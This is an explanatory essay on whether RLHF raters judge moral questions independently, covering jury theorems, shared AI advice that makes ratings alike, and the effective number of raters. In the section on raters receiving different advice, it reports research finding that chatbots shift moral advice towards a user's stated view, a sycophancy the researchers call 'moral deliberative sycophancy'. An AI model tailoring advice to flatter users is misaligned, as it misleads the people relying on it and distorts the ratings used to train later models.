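# What rater independence buys when moral questions lack a ground truth

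## What rater independence is and what it means for a moral question to lack a ground truth

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to judge the models' answers and use the judgments to train and test the models. These people are called raters, or sometimes annotators or labellers, and the raters whose judgments a developer combines for one purpose form a rater pool. Much of what raters judge is factual or stylistic, but some of it is moral, such as whether an answer would harm someone or whether a piece of advice treats a third party fairly. For moral questions the developer usually has no answer key, so it relies on having many raters and on the assumption that they answer independently. That assumption is now in doubt because raters can ask an AI system for moral advice before they answer, and many of them may be asking the same one.

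How serious the doubt is depends on two expressions that people use loosely, "independent" and "no ground truth".

### How developers use ratings

A user might ask a chatbot what to do because she promised to help her uncle move house next weekend, and someone has now offered her $2,000 for two days' work on the same dates. The developer asks 1,000 raters whether the chatbot should advise her to break the promise and take the money.

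The standard way to train a model on such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters compare or rank possible outputs, here an answer that favours breaking the promise and one that favours keeping it. Second, where several raters have judged the same output, the developer aggregates their judgments, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring outputs more often. A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, omits the last two steps and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

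The Bradley-Terry model, a common type of reward model, converts the split between raters into a difference between scores. When the model is fitted to a single comparison, the difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 600 of the 1,000 raters prefer the answer that favours breaking the promise, that answer scores ln(600/400), or about 0.41, higher than the other answer. If 800 prefer it, the difference is ln(800/200), or about 1.39. The calculation uses only the counts, so the result is the same whether the 800 raters reached their view separately or all read it in the same place.

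*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that ratings underlie safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs), as well as training. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75%), the researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd-workers or experts.

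Most of the major RLHF papers do not report how much their raters agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. In the analysis behind *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing only the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm on nearly one prompt in five. The choice of raters can therefore change the result, whether or not they are independent.

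A tally of 600 to 400 also presupposes that the raters answered the same question. Coyne points out that many instructions do not ensure this. A rater asked to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, her own moral sense, or what she takes to be the standards of her community. Rousseau similarly complained that a citizen who sells his vote answers a different question from the one the assembly asked. In an exchange on Rousseau and voting, *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), David Estlund concludes that adding up votes pools no wisdom when voters address different issues. In the promise case, one rater might consider what the user owes her uncle while another considers what a commercial product may safely say to strangers. From here on, we assume that all 1,000 raters have the same question in mind.

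### Two senses of independence

A set of ratings is statistically independent if, once you hold certain background facts fixed, knowing one rater's judgment doesn't help you predict another's.

Suppose each of 1,000 raters has a 60% chance of saying yes, the chatbot should advise breaking the promise. If the ratings are independent, learning that Rater 1 said yes leaves the chance for Rater 2 at 60%, and the number of yeses will nearly always fall between 550 and 650. Now suppose all the raters read the same newspaper advice column, which was equally likely to favour keeping promises or breaking them. Each rater has an 80% chance of saying yes if the column favoured breaking promises and a 40% chance if it favoured keeping them. The average chance is still 60%, but a yes from Rater 1 makes it more likely that the column favoured breaking promises, which raises the chance of a yes from Rater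 2 to about 67%. Although the raters never talk to each other, the total will be near 800 or near 400 and almost never near 600.

A common cause is a factor that influences several raters and so makes their judgments alike. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of a jury on a sunny day. If good weather makes each juror a little more lenient, then one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of good weather, and therefore of how the next juror will vote. Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but they don't remove common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several that remain, including shared evidence, a shared language and set of concepts, and conditions such as noise or heat.

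Rater pools also have common causes. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Coyne reports a similar channel in Anthropic's work of the same year. The wording of the question may be another common cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of survey research in which people who had no opinion on a question made up an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. If raters do this, the wording of a question influences everyone who answers it.

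Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four options for which background facts to hold fixed. The first is to hold nothing fixed. Even excellent jurors then fail the test, because their votes agree in response to the same fact of guilt or innocence. The second is to hold the correct answer fixed, which is the usual assumption in jury theorems (mathematical results about when majorities are reliable). This removes the harmless agreement but leaves the effect of the weather. The third is to hold all the common causes fixed, which makes the opinions independent as long as no opinion causes another. The fourth is to hold both the common causes and the correct answer fixed. In the newspaper example, anyone who knows which column ran learns nothing more about Rater 2 from Rater 1, so the ratings are independent given the column and dependent otherwise. A claim that raters are statistically independent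 must therefore specify which facts are held fixed.

Independent judgment, by contrast, is a rater's own assessment of the considerations, whether or not other people supplied them. It concerns how one rater reached a view, so the concept applies even to a pool of one. Estlund defends this notion in the 1989 exchange, against a reading of Rousseau on which citizens should vote without discussing the matter first. He writes that "deference is the culprit, not communication", where deference means adopting a view because an adviser recommended it. Estlund sees no reason to keep voters apart, because a voter who hears more information and does not defer will tend to judge better.

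Either kind of independence can be present without the other. Suppose the 1,000 raters discuss the question online for an hour before they answer. Someone says that the uncle has probably turned down other offers of help because he was counting on his niece. Several hundred raters who had not thought of this decide that it matters and change their minds. Each has judged for herself, but their ratings are now correlated because the discussion gave them the same considerations to weigh. The same may be true of the newspaper column's readers, if they weighed the columnist's argument and found it good.

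Ratings can also be statistically independent when no rater has assessed the question. If each rater phones a different friend and copies down the friend's verdict, the ratings are independent as long as the friends' views are unrelated. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that even common influences such as opinion leaders do not determine whether votes are statistically independent. He also argues that, under certain conditions, voters who defer to such leaders become individually more reliable while their votes remain independent.

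Banning discussion among raters does not guarantee either kind of independence, because they can still rely on the same source or copy someone outside the pool. Measuring the correlation among their ratings provides evidence only about statistical independence, and even then it cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared good reason.

### Three readings of "no ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" often means the label against which researchers score a model. In the stricter sense, it means a correct answer that is fixed independently of the raters and could be used to check their ratings. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on moral decisions by self-driving cars, has ground truth only in the first sense. Its labels follow from a written codebook. The utilitarian label is whichever action kills or injures the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian label is always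 "maintain course." The paper describes these labels both as independent of any individual's judgment and as the codified moral consensus of the annotation team. Both descriptions can be true, but a consensus that doesn't depend on any one member still depends on the team, so it cannot serve as an outside check on them.

People who say that a moral question has no ground truth in the strict sense may mean any of three different things.

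On the **hidden fact** reading, a moral fact exists but nobody can check it. Either the chatbot should advise the user to break her promise or it should not, whatever the 1,000 raters think, but no measurement or later event would reveal the answer. David Enoch is a prominent living defender of the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone believes or wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Hélène Landemore discusses a similar obstacle to checking, in decisions whose correctness stays uncertain because the truth never comes out. A criminal jury is often in this situation, since the defendant either did it or did not, but the jurors may never know which. On this reading, the raters can all be wrong together, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out that they are better than chance.

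On an ideal-judge view, the correct answer to a moral question is whatever suitably placed judges would conclude. In Roderick Firth's classic version, an act is right, roughly, if it would be approved by someone who knew all the non-moral facts, could vividly imagine how everyone was affected, and was impartial and consistent. This observer is hypothetical, so the standard does not change when the raters change their minds. Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude from their analysis standards that would change with the raters because they consist in the raters' own conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a moral standard people construct can serve as a fact, provided they constructed it before the decision.

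Ideal judges might not agree. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of disputes, including those over abortion and infant circumcision, that persist even among well-meaning people who want a resolution and have plenty of time. If Firth's observers split in the same way, the ideal-judges reading gives no answer to those questions. This is a reason for caution about that reading but hardly refutes it, because the paper relies on conceptual analysis of cases, and well-meaning people with plenty of time are still far from omniscient. A question about a promise to help an uncle move house is also much less contentious than abortion.

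**No further standard.** On this view, nothing makes an answer correct beyond people's views or the outcome of a fair procedure. J. L. Mackie is the best-known philosophical source for the negative half of the view, that there are no objective values. In political theory, Russell Muirhead made a related objection to Landemore, that in some domains of decision there is no truth for voters to find. If this is right, when 600 raters say yes and 400 say no, there is no further fact that either group has missed. One can still ask whose views the developer should have collected and whether the procedure for combining them was fair.

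These readings are easy to confuse. Snoswell and colleagues call moral ground truth unattainable outside extreme cases, and borrow from John Rawls the idea that people who reasonably disagree should aim at cooperation. They would therefore test whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range and come with adequate reasons, not whether they match a crowd's. This position fits the hidden-fact reading as well as the no-standard one, because a fact can exist and still be unattainable, and Rawls deliberately left the question of moral truth open. Someone who believes in moral facts can favour a fair procedure because nobody has access to those facts.

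Coyne sorts rating tasks slightly differently, into three groups. Tasks in the first group, such as judging whether a dose of medicine is safe, have a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Tasks in the second, such as judging whether a word is offensive, have a standard made up of a community's beliefs. In the third, reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, so Coyne argues that developers should not treat ratings of these tasks as evidence. The second and third groups both fall under the no-standard reading as stated above. Neither corresponds to ideal judges, since a community can believe things it would reject on reflection.

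The choice of reading affects what statistical independence can mean. If a hidden fact or ideal judges determine the correct answer, we can in principle hold that answer fixed and ask whether the raters' errors are correlated. If there is no further standard, there are no errors in that sense, and we can hold fixed only the common causes of the raters' judgments.

### What independence might be good for

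Independence might improve accuracy by making the pool's combined answer more likely to be correct. It might improve representativeness by keeping the ratings faithful to the moral views the developer wants the pool to represent. It might also improve legitimacy by giving the people the model affects a reason to accept the result even when they disagree with it.

These goods correspond roughly to roles that Coyne finds for raters in the RLHF literature. Raters can supply evidence about a fact or about what their community believes, or they can exercise authority, like a small legislature chosen at random from the public. Coyne also describes an extension model, in which raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves. The best rater in this role answers as the designers would, so independence of either kind is mostly a hindrance. The InstructGPT researchers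 said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the 1,000 raters in the promise case are there to apply company policy, a shared source that taught them all the policy would help.

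## How AI advice makes raters' moral judgments alike

The newspaper column in the earlier example could influence its readers only on the question the columnist chose, but a chatbot will answer almost any moral question a rater asks, including the exact one she is paid to rate. If many of the 1,000 raters in the promise case consult the same chatbot, or different chatbots that give similar answers, the advice becomes a common cause of their ratings.

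### Three routes from the adviser to the rating

AI advice reaches raters most directly through the developer's own software. To save time or money, a developer can have a language model propose a rating and ask raters to confirm or correct it. Every rater of a question then sees the same suggestion, and the developer knows what it was.

Raters can also seek advice themselves by pasting the task into a chatbot and reading the reply before they answer. The developer usually doesn't know which raters did this, which chatbot they used or what it replied. Two raters who paste the same text into the same chatbot will tend to get similar advice, though not always identical, because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

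In the third route, AI advice influences a rater before the rating task begins. She may have asked a chatbot whether she could skip a friend's wedding for a work trip, and formed a view about promises that she now applies to the uncle. Banning AI use during the task wouldn't prevent this, because the conversation has already happened. She may not remember it or realize that her view came from it.

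### A weighted average of own view and advice

Suppose each rater marks on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly she agrees that the chatbot should advise breaking the promise. A simple model of her answer is:

rating = (1 − w) × own view + w × advice

Her own view is the rating she would have given without the advice. The advice is the position the chatbot recommends, placed on the same scale. The weight w ranges from 0, where the rater ignores the advice, to 1, where she copies it.

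Suppose the raters' own views average 55, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. If the views follow a bell curve, about 600 of the 1,000 raters are above the midpoint of 50, as in the original 600-to-400 split. Now suppose the chatbot recommends keeping the promise, which is 20 on the scale, and every rater gives this advice a weight of 0.3 and their own view a weight of 0.7. The average rating falls to 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 20 = 44.5. The advice adds the same 6 points to every rating, so raters differ only through their own views, which now have a weight of 0.7. The distance between any two raters therefore shrinks to 70% of what it was, and the standard deviation falls from 20 to 14.

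Only about 350 raters are now above 50. If they all prefer the answer that favours breaking the promise and the rest prefer the other answer, the Bradley-Terry score difference changes from +0.41 to about −0.62. The majority has reversed, although no rater moved more than 30% of the way to the chatbot's position.

As in the newspaper example, these ratings can still be statistically independent once we hold the advice fixed. From Rater 1's rating of 41 you can work out that her own view was 50, but not what Rater 2 thinks. When a developer collects one round of ratings, the advice is fixed because the chatbot gave only one piece of it. A pool of unadvised raters whose own views averaged 44.5, with a standard deviation of 14, would produce the same data, so no test for correlation among the ratings could distinguish the two pools.

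The correlation appears when we treat the advice as uncertain. If the chatbot was equally likely to recommend 20 or 80, and we don't know which it recommended, the correlation between any two raters' ratings is about 0.29.

To detect the influence, a developer therefore needs ratings from people who received different advice or none. It could randomly choose some raters to go without advice. The two groups' averages would differ by w times the distance between the advice and the average of the raters' own views, or 10.5 points in the example. Or it could give one random group advice at 20 and another advice at 80. Their averages would differ by 0.3 × 60 = 18 points, and the developer could divide by 60 to find w without knowing the raters' own views. The first comparison is hard to make for the third route, because raters who receive no advice during the task may have absorbed it months earlier.

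The spread shrinks by 30% only because the model makes the simplifying assumption that every rater gives the advice the same weight. If 300 raters copy the advice and 700 ignore it, the average is again 44.5, but the standard deviation rises to about 23, because the copiers form a cluster at 20. The weight also doesn't show whether a rater found the chatbot's reasons convincing or simply deferred to it.

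### Suggested labels in an annotation task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the first route in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, five people annotated each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in which New Yorkers discussed vaccine decisions and community support during COVID-19. They chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

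A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. One saw them as a line of text, another saw the same line with AI named as the source, and the third saw a form with the suggested labels already highlighted. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
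|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three formats, and the 38% comes from the group with highlighted labels. When the researchers repeated the text version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, the overlap was smaller but still high, at 65% for three of five annotators.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain much of this. The annotators given suggestions failed comprehension checks about as often as the control group and reported understanding the task better. They also took longer on each excerpt, although part of the extra time was for answering whether the suggestions had helped.

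The suggestions changed what the annotations seemed to show about the speakers. In the control group, a majority of annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts. In the group that saw text suggestions from GPT-4, a majority applied it to 19. A health department using the second group's labels instead of the control group's would have concluded that data mattered far more to New Yorkers' decisions about vaccines.

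They also changed how good GPT-4 seemed to be. Researchers often score a model's labels against those of a human majority using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly added and missed labels. GPT-4's average F1 was .47 against the control group's majority and .79 against the majority of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text, even though its labels were the same in both comparisons. A developer with only the second set of annotations would have seen a model that seemed capable and annotators who largely agreed with one another, and could have taken that agreement as a sign of quality.

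The task was subjective but not moral. Unaided annotators showed only low to medium agreement, as raters might on a moral question, but they were judging whether a speaker expressed mistrust, not whether someone may break a promise. People may hold firmer views on moral questions and give advice less weight. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that specialists, or people with ties to the community under discussion, might resist suggestions that crowdworkers accept.

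### Contradictory advice about the trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, report an early experiment on moral advice, now mainly of historical interest. It dates from December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old. They asked the chatbot in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers varied. They kept three answers in favour and three against, then recruited 1,851 US residents to each read one answer and judge a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where only one person would die. In the "bridge" version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path.

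Participants in this study read one of two opposing pieces of advice, and their judgments differed accordingly. In the bridge case, the advice determined which side had the majority. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human "moral advisor". Schroeder and colleagues similarly found high uptake whether or not they named AI as the source, so telling raters that advice comes from an AI system may do little to reduce its influence.

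Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer about w. The researchers analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this in advance, but people who remember advice may also be the ones it influenced most. The experiment also had no unadvised group, so we can't tell whether both kinds of advice had an effect or only one.

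Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, addressed the second problem by comparing advised participants in Japan with 111 people who had answered without advice in an earlier survey. Advice written by GPT-4 shifted judgments in the switch case but had no significant effect in the bridge case, where Krügel and colleagues had found a reversal. Ikeda suggests that people are harder to influence when a judgment rests on strong negative emotion, which the thought of pushing someone off a bridge may evoke. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also differed in country, in the model that wrote the advice and in which participants the researchers analysed. Still, the weight people give to advice seems to depend on the question, so a developer who measures w on one moral question can't assume it holds for the rest.

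Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the judgments participants said they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read. If people can't subtract the influence of advice they have just read, they seem unlikely to manage it for a conversation months ago. Asking raters to disregard past AI advice, or to report how much it affected them, is therefore unlikely to recover their own views.

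### When raters receive different advice

In the studies described so far, everyone in a group received the same advice or one of a few answers chosen by the researchers. Real conversations vary more. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, June 2026) simulated 48,000 moral conversations with four models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each conversation concerned one of 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and a scripted user raised one consideration for an action and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the two considerations, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user had stated a view. Another model then scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

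Reversing the order of the considerations switched the advice between for and against in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the considerations over two messages switched it in 10% to 24%. When the user stated a view, the average advice of three of the models moved towards that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. The models that agreed more with the user also used more language justifying the user's preference, which Tennant and colleagues call "moral deliberative sycophancy".

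When each rater in the weighted model gets her own advice, random differences in that advice restore a little of the lost spread and largely cancel out in the average. A chatbot that instead repeats each rater's own view back to her changes no ratings, whatever the value of w, while one that exaggerates her view widens disagreement. Suppose two raters start at 40 and 70, and their chatbots recommend 20 and 90. With w = 0.3, their ratings become 34 and 76, so the gap grows from 30 points to 42.

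The average shifts in the simulation are too small to have much of this effect. Even the most agreeable model's advice would differ by only about 13 points on a 100-point scale between a user in favour and a user against. If two raters' own views are 40 points apart, identical advice with w = 0.3 would reduce the gap to 28 points, and advice tailored by this amount would reduce it to about 32. But shifts in individual cases were as large as 1.5 points on the two-point scale, and a real user who argues for her position over many messages might receive more agreeable advice than the simulated user, who stated a view in a single sentence.

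How much the advice varies probably also depends on the route. The order of the considerations made a significant difference to the advice only when the user raised them in separate messages. Raters who paste the developer's task into a chatbot send the same considerations in the same order in one message, which removes much of this variety. People who discussed their own problems over several messages, and mentioned what they wanted to do, would have received more varied advice. On this evidence, the second route should make raters' judgments more alike than the third does, at least when they paste the task into the same chatbot.

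Tennant and colleagues did not vary the wording of their questions, but others have. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas with ten models, and separated the effects of the question's wording, the answer words and the order of the options. All the models had some bias of this kind, but its form varied from model to model. When the models instead rated each option on a numerical scale, they ranked the dilemmas broadly similarly, and their free-text answers largely matched those ratings. Models can therefore be sensitive to wording and still agree a good deal about the substance.

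### Leanings that many models share

Random differences in advice tend to cancel out over 1,000 raters, but a leaning shared by all the chatbots does not. If every chatbot in use leans 10 points further towards keeping promises than the raters do, and w = 0.3, the ratings will move 3 points in that direction on average. This happens even if the raters use chatbots from different companies.

There is some evidence that models agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), leading models agreed with one another on moral labels 91% of the time on average, while the best three matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time. That difference is small, but it was larger in Schroeder and colleagues' annotation task, where Llama's labels had an F1 of .62 against GPT-4's and .44 against those of the unaided human majority.

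The best-studied leaning that models share is towards inaction. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 US participants on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models endorsed doing nothing more often than the participants did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. In an example from 404 Media, a person is on an important call while their roommate is in trouble. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on it rather than help.

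In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for a leaning towards inaction, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version he will do it only if you tell him to, and the question is whether to tell him. In the second he will do it unless you stop him, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times means choosing inaction twice, although the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second. Every model did this on some pairs, at rates from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

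The leaning is widespread but uneven. Three models, including Grok 4.3, more often made the opposite mistake, recommending action in both versions. The rates would also be lower for ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which simulated adherents of different moral theories disagreed, and these produced more inaction than randomly selected ones did. When the researchers asked eight of the models to reason before answering, the average rate fell from 30% to 14%, which matters because chatbots usually give some reasoning with their moral advice.

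The measure also gives a model biased towards the word "no" the same score as one biased towards inaction, because "no" always means inaction in these scenarios. Huang found that the strongest apparent tendency to say "no", in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, came almost entirely from the answer word and its place in the list of options. Some newer models favoured the affirmative verdict instead. A rater who asks an open question and gets a paragraph in reply may never encounter the bias towards "no", but one who pastes in a yes-or-no rating task might.

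Models may also lean towards the same values. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), most models gave more weight than US adults do to the moral concerns that liberals stress, and less to those that conservatives stress. This result is preliminary because the samples were small, and models from different companies differed systematically. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models reproduced the distribution of human judgments only where people largely agreed, and their explanations drew on a narrower set of values. If this carries over to advice, exposure to AI will distort a pool's ratings most on contested questions, where a developer has the most reason to want many raters.

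Raters may have helped produce some of these leanings. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the biases towards inaction and "no" in the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. Maier attributes these biases to training on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. If so, one group of raters could reward a leaning, and the next group could receive it as advice and might reward it again. None of these experiments followed a model through successive rounds of training, so the strength of such a loop is unknown.

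## What independence does for accuracy, with and without a correct answer

In the weighted-average example, advice from one chatbot reversed the raters' majority. The effect on the pool's accuracy depends on which side was right, how reliable the raters were on their own, and how reliable the chatbot was. The mathematics of group decisions relates these factors, but most of it assumes that there is a correct answer.

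### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one of the answers is correct. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about such groups in 1785. It has two premises:

- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above 1/2.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

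If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each rater is right with probability 0.6, close to 60% of the votes in a very large pool will be correct, which is a majority. A small pool can still produce a wrong majority by chance. A majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

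When independent raters tend to be wrong, their majority is even less accurate than a single rater. If each of the 101 raters is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

### Why voting separately is not enough

The same things can still influence raters who vote separately, like the weather in the jury example, and the correct answer can be one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time when the user should keep her promise and 55% of the time when she should break it. Learning that Rater 1 was right makes it more likely that the user should keep her promise, and so more likely that Rater 2 was right too. This correlation disappears among cases with the same correct answer.

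Having raters judge independently doesn't remove the correlation that comes from shared evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that you know a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. You would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well.

In their model, the facts of the case influence the jurors' votes only through the evidence. A juror is competent if they are more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation, but that interpretation may be wrong because the evidence is misleading, as when wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that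 the evidence isn't misleading, and adding jurors can't raise it above that limit.

Suppose the defendant was as likely to be guilty as innocent before the trial, and the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Even a unanimous guilty verdict from ten million jurors would then justify only 90% confidence in guilt, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

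Rater pools face a similar limit even if nobody consults an AI system. All 1,000 raters in the promise case read the same short description. If it leaves out that the uncle has a bad back and nobody else to ask, adding raters won't supply those facts. If the raters also read the same chatbot reply, it becomes part of their shared evidence, raising the limit if it adds something relevant and true and lowering it if it misleads.

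Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent and voters are competent. Each premise is reasonable for some choice of what to hold fixed, but the two are almost never reasonable for the same choice. If all the common causes of the votes are held fixed, including the evidence, the votes are plausibly independent. But voters must then be right more often than not in every specific situation, including one where an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on CCTV, which is implausible. Competence is much more plausible as an average over many cases, but then the common causes vary from case to case and correlate the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

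Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by weakening the competence premise. They hold the common causes fixed and assume only that situations favouring the truth are at least as common as equally strong situations favouring error. For example, voters must be 70% reliable at least as often as they are 30% reliable. Larger groups are still more reliable on this assumption, but their reliability approaches the probability that the situation favours the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither side. This limit is below 1 unless voters are competent in every situation.

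This version suits raters who share an AI adviser. An adviser that leans towards inaction will help them on questions where inaction is right and mislead them on questions where it is wrong. On the misleading questions, adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. This version also removes a common objection to letting raters talk. Whatever they learn from one another becomes part of the situation held fixed, so discussion doesn't violate the independence premise, and it may make them more competent.

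### When many raters copy one adviser

Suppose 40 of the 101 raters copy one adviser that is right 70% of the time, while the other 61 are still each right with probability 0.6 and judge independently of the adviser and of one another. If the adviser is right, the majority is almost certainly right. If the adviser is wrong, at least 51 of the other 61 raters would have to be right to outvote the copiers, which almost never happens. The majority is therefore right about 70% of the time, down from 98% when all 101 judged independently.

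Each copier's reliability has risen from 60% to 70%, raising the pool's average to about 64%. But the copiers' mistakes can no longer cancel out.

If the adviser is right 99% of the time, copying helps.

| Raters who copy the adviser | Majority right, adviser right 70% of the time | Majority right, adviser right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 101 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 of 101 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 20 of 101 | 80% | 99.3% |
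| 40 of 101 | 70% | 99.0% |

When 40 raters copy the adviser, it improves accuracy only if it is right more than 98% of the time, because the majority it replaces is already that reliable. Beating a single rater's 60% is not enough. The value of independence therefore depends on how reliable its replacement is. Even the excellent adviser helps most when few raters copy it, because the others can then sometimes outvote it when it is wrong.

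In a very large pool, independent raters can correct an adviser's mistakes only if few enough raters copy the adviser. Suppose the adviser is wrong, a share c of the raters copies it, and each of the others is correct with probability p. The share of correct votes is then (1 − c) × p, which is a majority only if c is below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.6, this threshold is one sixth. Dietrich and Spiekermann report the same threshold from models of "opinion leaders" that Boland and colleagues published in 1989. Below the threshold, the independent raters in a large pool almost always correct the adviser's mistakes, while above it the pool is about as reliable as the adviser.

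These numbers are consistent with Estlund's 1994 argument that deference can make voters more reliable without making their votes dependent. His claim holds only under certain conditions, and copying a single fallible adviser whose answer we don't know in advance violates them. If the 40 raters instead copied 40 different advisers, each right 70% of the time and with unrelated mistakes, all the votes would be independent and the majority would be right about 99.8% of the time, more often than if nobody had deferred. If the copiers split equally between two such advisers, the majority would be right about 89% of the time.

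The number of copiers and the reliability of each adviser are the same in all three cases. Only the number of unrelated advisers differs, so it matters a great deal whether different chatbots make different mistakes.

### The effective number of raters

Correlation also reduces what a developer gains by averaging ratings on a scale. Suppose each of n ratings has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

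nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

where the first term comes from the individual ratings and the second from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent ratings has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, which is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

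For 1,000 raters with a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. A correlation that small would be easy to overlook, since one rater's answer would explain only 0.25% of the variation in another's, but it applies to nearly half a million pairs. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, however many raters the developer recruits. The first 100 raters give an effective number of about 17, so the other 900 add only about three.

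*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to AI judges, which developers increasingly use alongside or instead of human raters. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. He treated as correct the most common answer among 100 people who had already judged each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones.

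The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets and a test of preferences between chatbot answers, the panel was again equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges.

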